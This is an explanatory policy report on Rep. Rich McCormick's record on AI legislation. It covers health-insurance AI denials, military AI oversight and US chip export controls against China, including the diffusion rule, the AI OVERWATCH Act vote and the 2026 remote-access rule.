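The dispute in Congress has centered on the use of AI to deny care. Insurers often require a doctor to get approval before a test or treatment, a process called prior authorization. The Washington Examiner reported that in an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, 93% said prior authorization delayed care. The Examiner also cited a survey in which most health insurers said they used AI on these requests and up to 12% used it to process automated denials.

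On 1 September 2026, Democrats Greg Landsman of Ohio and Kim Schrier of Washington and Republicans Buddy Carter of Georgia and Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced the Doctors Not AI Act in the House. Under the bill, only a licensed health professional with suitable expertise could deny care as medically unnecessary, and only after independently reviewing the patient's circumstances. Insurers could still use AI to help process claims, according to *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (Office of Rep. Greg Landsman, 2026).

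Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people on Medicare, already had to have a physician or other qualified professional review a denial on medical grounds. But a reviewer who receives hundreds of AI recommendations a day may simply approve them. The bill would make this easier to detect by requiring insurers to keep the AI's output in the record and make it available to patients, according to the Office of Rep. Tom Barrett's *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026).

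A narrower bill from July addresses the same weakness in Medicare Advantage. It would require physicians to attest that they had used their own judgment and that AI had not dictated the denial, and would allow the health secretary to audit the plans, according to LeadingAge's *New Bill Aims to Rein in AI-Driven MA Prior Authorization Denials*. One of its two sponsors is Greg Murphy, the Republican surgeon who argued in 2023 that states should regulate medical AI. He can support both positions because Medicare is a federal program. He said Congress must protect "the physician-in-the-loop" in the Office of Rep. Greg Murphy's *Murphy Co-Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Prevent AI Increasing Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

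The Doctors Not AI Act would not stop Utah's pilots, because it covers insurers' decisions, not prescribing. Someone could reasonably support both the act and the pilots. An insurer saves money when its software refuses treatment, and the patient may not know enough to object. Nolla's patients choose the service, and its AI can offer only a short list of fairly mild treatments. But a company that prescribes for a subscription fee has a financial interest in treating more people, and Fadul already hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13.

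McCormick was not among the four members who introduced the Doctors Not AI Act, and he has no known public position on it or on Utah's pilots. Members often add their names to a bill later, so his absence from the original four is weak evidence of his views.

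## National security, chips and competition with China

The national security chapter of the task force's report is mostly about how the US military uses AI and how Congress should supervise it. McCormick has worked more on the advanced chips that companies need to train and run AI models. Since 2023 he has tried to keep China from using American chips while helping American companies sell them almost everywhere else.

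### The national security chapter

The task force found that AI is critical to national security and that American adversaries are adopting it for military use. It also found that AI could greatly improve the Defense Department's business processes. For example, a program that predicts when a part will fail can keep more aircraft flying.

Such programs help only if users know the programs' limits. If a developer tested a target-recognition system mainly in deserts, an officer who doesn't know this may trust it too much in a forest. The task force recommended that Congress support more AI training in the department, as well as international cooperation on military AI.

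On autonomous weapons, the task force started from the Pentagon's existing policy, which requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy does not require a person to approve every strike, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The task force recommended "robust oversight" of the department's policies and urged the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead in holding hearings, according to The Washington Times (2024).

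The task force left the hardest question to others. It did not say how much human judgment is enough when autonomous weapons are used, or ask Congress to write a minimum into law. Hearings can expose a weak policy only if members know enough to ask about it. McCormick sits on the House Armed Services Committee and could press for such hearings, though none of his known statements on AI deals with autonomous weapons.

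The chapter's recommendations also don't settle which countries should be able to buy advanced American chips. McCormick took a position on part of that question seven months before the task force existed.

### The CLOUD AI Act

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent chips located outside the country. For example, a cloud provider might keep the chips in a data center in Malaysia, while a customer in Beijing sends its data and programs over the internet and gets back a trained model.

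The CLOUD AI Act was meant to stop China from remotely using chips that export controls (government limits on sales abroad) prevented it from buying. Rep. Rich McCormick's office (2023) announced in July of that year that he had co-authored the bill. The other cosponsors were Republican Michael Lawler of New York and Democrats Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Jasmine Crockett of Texas. McCormick said China must not "oppress their own people by abusing our technology".

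He had identified a real gap. The main export control law, passed in 2018, does not explicitly address remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which Sen. Dave McCormick's office released when the Pennsylvania senator proposed his own remedy. The gap was still open in June 2026, when two other House members introduced a bill against renting restricted chips through American cloud companies, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office.

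A ban on renting chips is harder to enforce than a ban on shipping them. A Chinese developer can open a subsidiary in Singapore or go through a reseller, and the cloud provider may see only an ordinary customer with a valid credit card. McCormick did not explain in his 2023 announcement how providers would find out who was really using their machines.

### Sanctions and the fight over the diffusion rule

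In February 2025 McCormick introduced H.R. 1486, the Economic Espionage Prevention Act, with John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China. The bill would let the government sanction foreign companies and people that violate US export controls, steal American intellectual property or support Russia's military. McCormick was especially concerned that China was supplying Russia with semiconductors and machine tools for the war in Ukraine, according to his office's *Congressman Rich McCormick Introduces H.R. 1486, The Economic Espionage Prevention Act* (2025). The House passed the bill that spring.

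Sanctions can deter a large company that needs American banks or customers. They work less well against a smuggler who can quickly register a new firm, and they take effect after the chips have arrived. The Biden administration had tried to prevent such smuggling by limiting how many chips most countries could buy.

The Biden administration's diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, put every country in one of three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain and Japan, were in the first tier and faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the third tier and could not get the chips. Every other country was in the second tier and could generally import the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Companies that met security conditions could get permission to exceed this limit.

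The caps were meant to limit how many chips smugglers could divert to China or cloud companies could rent to Chinese customers, and to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and its closest allies.

On 30 April 2025, McCormick and Scott Franklin of Florida, who also served on the task force, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule or change it fundamentally. In their letter (Rep. Rich McCormick's office, 2025), they shared the goal of preventing chips from being diverted to China. But they objected that the second tier held more than 150 countries, including some NATO allies and EU members, and that companies would lose access to fast-growing markets in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Europe.

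The two congressmen feared that China would "eagerly fill" the resulting vacuum, as it had in 5G telephone networks. A government that wants a data center larger than its cap allows may buy Chinese chips instead. Its engineers then learn to write software for those chips, which makes the next purchase more likely to be Chinese too. American chipmakers would have less revenue to spend on designing better chips. The congressmen called this loss of markets and revenue their "central concern".

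McCormick and Franklin overstated the rule's reach when they wrote that it limited sales "regardless of cluster size or use case". A buyer in the second tier could order roughly 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance, and a university or hospital would rarely need that many. The caps mattered mainly to governments and companies planning very large data centers.

The comparison with 5G is also weak. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, won many 5G contracts when the United States had no large manufacturer of mobile network equipment left. Washington had not capped American exports. In AI chips, Nvidia was the world leader, and China was short of good chips for its own developers. China could hardly have supplied 150 countries at once. Over a decade, however, any orders it won could have helped its chipmakers improve, so McCormick's worry was more reasonable as a long-term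 concern than as a short-term one.

McCormick gave his reasons at greater length in a 12 May op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *Don’t let AI slip away* (2025). He said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had echoed in a recent conversation what other leaders in the semiconductor and computer industries had told him. McCormick wrote that government and private industry "must move in lockstep". He also called export controls essential, provided that the government applied them precisely and flexibly.

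Nvidia stood to gain a great deal from the rule's withdrawal, and its head was the only person McCormick named as a source for his views on AI policy. That doesn't make his arguments wrong. McCormick also wrote that he had "led the charge" against the rule, but Republican senators, including Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker, had asked Lutnick to withdraw it about three weeks before McCormick did, according to *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from Wicker's office.

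The Commerce Department formally announced the rule's withdrawal the day after the op-ed appeared, two days before companies had to start complying. Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to keep parts of the rule. They asked that its replacement discourage companies from moving AI infrastructure overseas and guard against misuse of exported technology.

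McCormick and Franklin had offered to help write "a more targeted and effective approach", but the administration struggled to produce one. It circulated a draft rule on global access to AI chips in late February 2026, then withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

### Selling widely while keeping chips from China

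McCormick's positions are compatible in principle, because an American company can sell chips to Poland or Malaysia and still refuse to serve the Chinese military.

Any chip sold abroad might be smuggled to China or rented to a Chinese company. The diffusion rule dealt with that risk crudely, by limiting the total number sold abroad. Without caps, the government has to know where the chips are and who is using them. A targeted framework would need a method for finding this out more than anything else, but the letter to Lutnick contained none.

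In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill from other members that would require certain chips to have security mechanisms that verify their location, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Such a check can detect a chip diverted from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but not a customer in Shenzhen remotely using a chip that is still in Malaysia, which is the problem McCormick raised in 2023.

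McCormick discussed foreign markets again on 3 November 2025 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The event covered the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and how America could secure its lead in AI, according to the institute's *Congressman Rich McCormick on Securing American AI Leadership* (2025). "If we're not the industry standard of the world, who will be?" he asked, in remarks that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. "Certainly, it will be China."

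He presumably meant that other countries should build on American chips and software. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for information policy, made the argument more fully to Roll Call. He said that China uses data to monitor its citizens and uses networks to suppress dissent, and that American technology could carry different values to the countries that adopt it. That is plausible for some products, but a government can run a surveillance program as easily on an Nvidia chip as on a Chinese one.

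Lang also distinguished between preventing China from developing AI and making China depend on American technology. McCormick's 2023 bill takes the first approach. His letter and op-ed were about making other countries depend on American technology, and did not call for selling China the chips it was then barred from buying. In January 2026, McCormick faced a vote on sales to China itself.

### The vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act

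President Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, with 25% of the money going to the US government. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to give Congress a say in such sales.

The bill set two thresholds of computing power for chips. A company would need a license to export a chip above the lower threshold to a country of concern, and could not export a chip above the higher threshold there at all. The ban would keep Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips out of China for at least two years. Congress could also block a license by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

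The committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one voting present. McCormick and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted no, and neither explained why at the meeting, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Moolenaar, McCormick's partner on H.R. 1486, was an original cosponsor and called the vote "a critical step toward protecting America's technological edge" in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).

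Mast believes that computing power sold to a Chinese company for civilian use also reaches China's military. Advanced chips can support command systems, cyber operations and nuclear weapons development, so he wanted Congress to review these sales as it has reviewed major arms sales since 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

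Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wants "a red line" against ever sending American AI chips to China. His bill, the GAIN AI Act, would give American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before a manufacturer could export them to countries under arms embargoes. *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from Banks's office, reports that Mast called the chips America's "keystone" in the race and said they could offset China's industrial strengths.

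This argument is persuasive while chips are scarce. A Chinese laboratory that buys 100,000 H200s can train larger models and run more copies of them, and American customers can no longer buy those chips. A coalition letter published by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter controls, described the American lead as "real but fragile" and the result of deliberate policy. If so, Congress has good reason to make it harder for a president to trade that policy away in a tariff negotiation.

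Supporters of sales reply that the permitted chips are not the most advanced and that selling them keeps Beijing dependent on American technology, as Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) explained. A total ban would give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, which would use the extra money to improve its chips. But China can buy American chips while developing its own. Sales delay Chinese self-sufficiency only if they take customers from Chinese chipmakers, and Beijing can limit that by telling its companies to buy some Chinese chips.

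McCormick may have voted as he did because he accepted the case for sales, or because he wanted to leave such decisions to the president. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the bill, agreeing with a post that it "handicaps Trump's ability" to deal with China. Or McCormick may have shared the view of Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, that Congress "is not a good regulator".

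His earlier worry about losing markets in friendly countries does not explain the vote well, because the bill's main restrictions were on countries of concern. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation told Republicans before the vote that the bill would speed up exports to allies.

The vote doesn't strictly contradict the CLOUD AI Act either. That bill would have stopped China from renting chips it could not buy, so its reach depended on the Commerce Department's list. If the department lets China buy H200s, such a rule would no longer stop China from renting them. McCormick could consistently want the executive branch to choose which chips to restrict and Congress to close the loopholes. Still, his 2023 warning about American technology strengthening China's military applies as much to an H200 in a Chinese data center as to a rented one in Malaysia, and he has not publicly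 reconciled that warning with the vote.

He continued to work on export controls after the vote. In April 2026 the same committee voted 44 to 0 to approve his bill H.R. 7962, which concerns how agencies settle disagreements over exports, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The Commerce Department issues most licenses for sensitive civilian goods, but the State, Defense and Energy departments can object, and unresolved disputes can go up to the president. Changes to that process can affect which sales go ahead, although they are less visible than a ban and easier for both parties to support.

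### Data centers and cloud security

McCormick's other work on AI in 2026 was about domestic computing, including the Science Committee's February hearing on data centers, *Powering America's AI Future*. Selling chips abroad can conflict with building domestic data centers when chips are scarce. Warren and Rounds had wanted to keep the diffusion rule's incentives for companies to build in the United States. McCormick also seems to want companies to build there, but he asked Lutnick to scrap or rework the whole rule and did not single out the incentives as worth keeping.

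Two of his bills from that year deal with protecting American data. In May he and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the National Defense Data Resilience Act, which concerns how quickly the government must restore critical systems and data after a cyberattack. The bill would set enforceable recovery standards, according to *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Federal Government Data* (2026), from Subramanyam's office.

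On 26 October McCormick introduced the Common-Sense Cloud Security Act. According to his office, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the agencies his subcommittee oversees, to update standards for protecting sensitive data in the cloud and preventing attacks. The similarly named CLOUD AI Act, a 2023 bill, was meant instead to stop Chinese users from accessing American chips.

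### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Three weeks later, the Commerce Department acted on rented chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). McCormick's bill had addressed much the same problem more than three years earlier.

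The bill McCormick's office described is stricter than the rule because it would ensure China could not remotely use restricted chips. The rule requires a license, which the department can grant or refuse, and covers data centers that supply a significant amount of computing power, so a Chinese customer renting a few chips may not trigger it. This threshold makes the rule easier for cloud companies to follow, but a developer could try to stay below it at each provider by splitting its work among several.

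If the CLOUD AI Act had passed, it would also have been more durable than a rule, because only Congress could have repealed it. The department can withdraw a rule on its own, as it did with the diffusion rule.

Some evidence suggests that remote access matters as much as McCormick thought. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centers. But Moonshot also reportedly trained its Kimi K3 model on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. A rule on overseas data centers does not address chips already smuggled into China.

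The new rule is closer to what McCormick asked Lutnick for in 2025 than the diffusion rule was, because it depends on whom a data center serves and does not cap what a whole country can buy. McCormick has made no known public comment on the new rule. Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the annual defense bill in early December 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If those controls reach the House floor, McCormick may have to vote on chip exports again.
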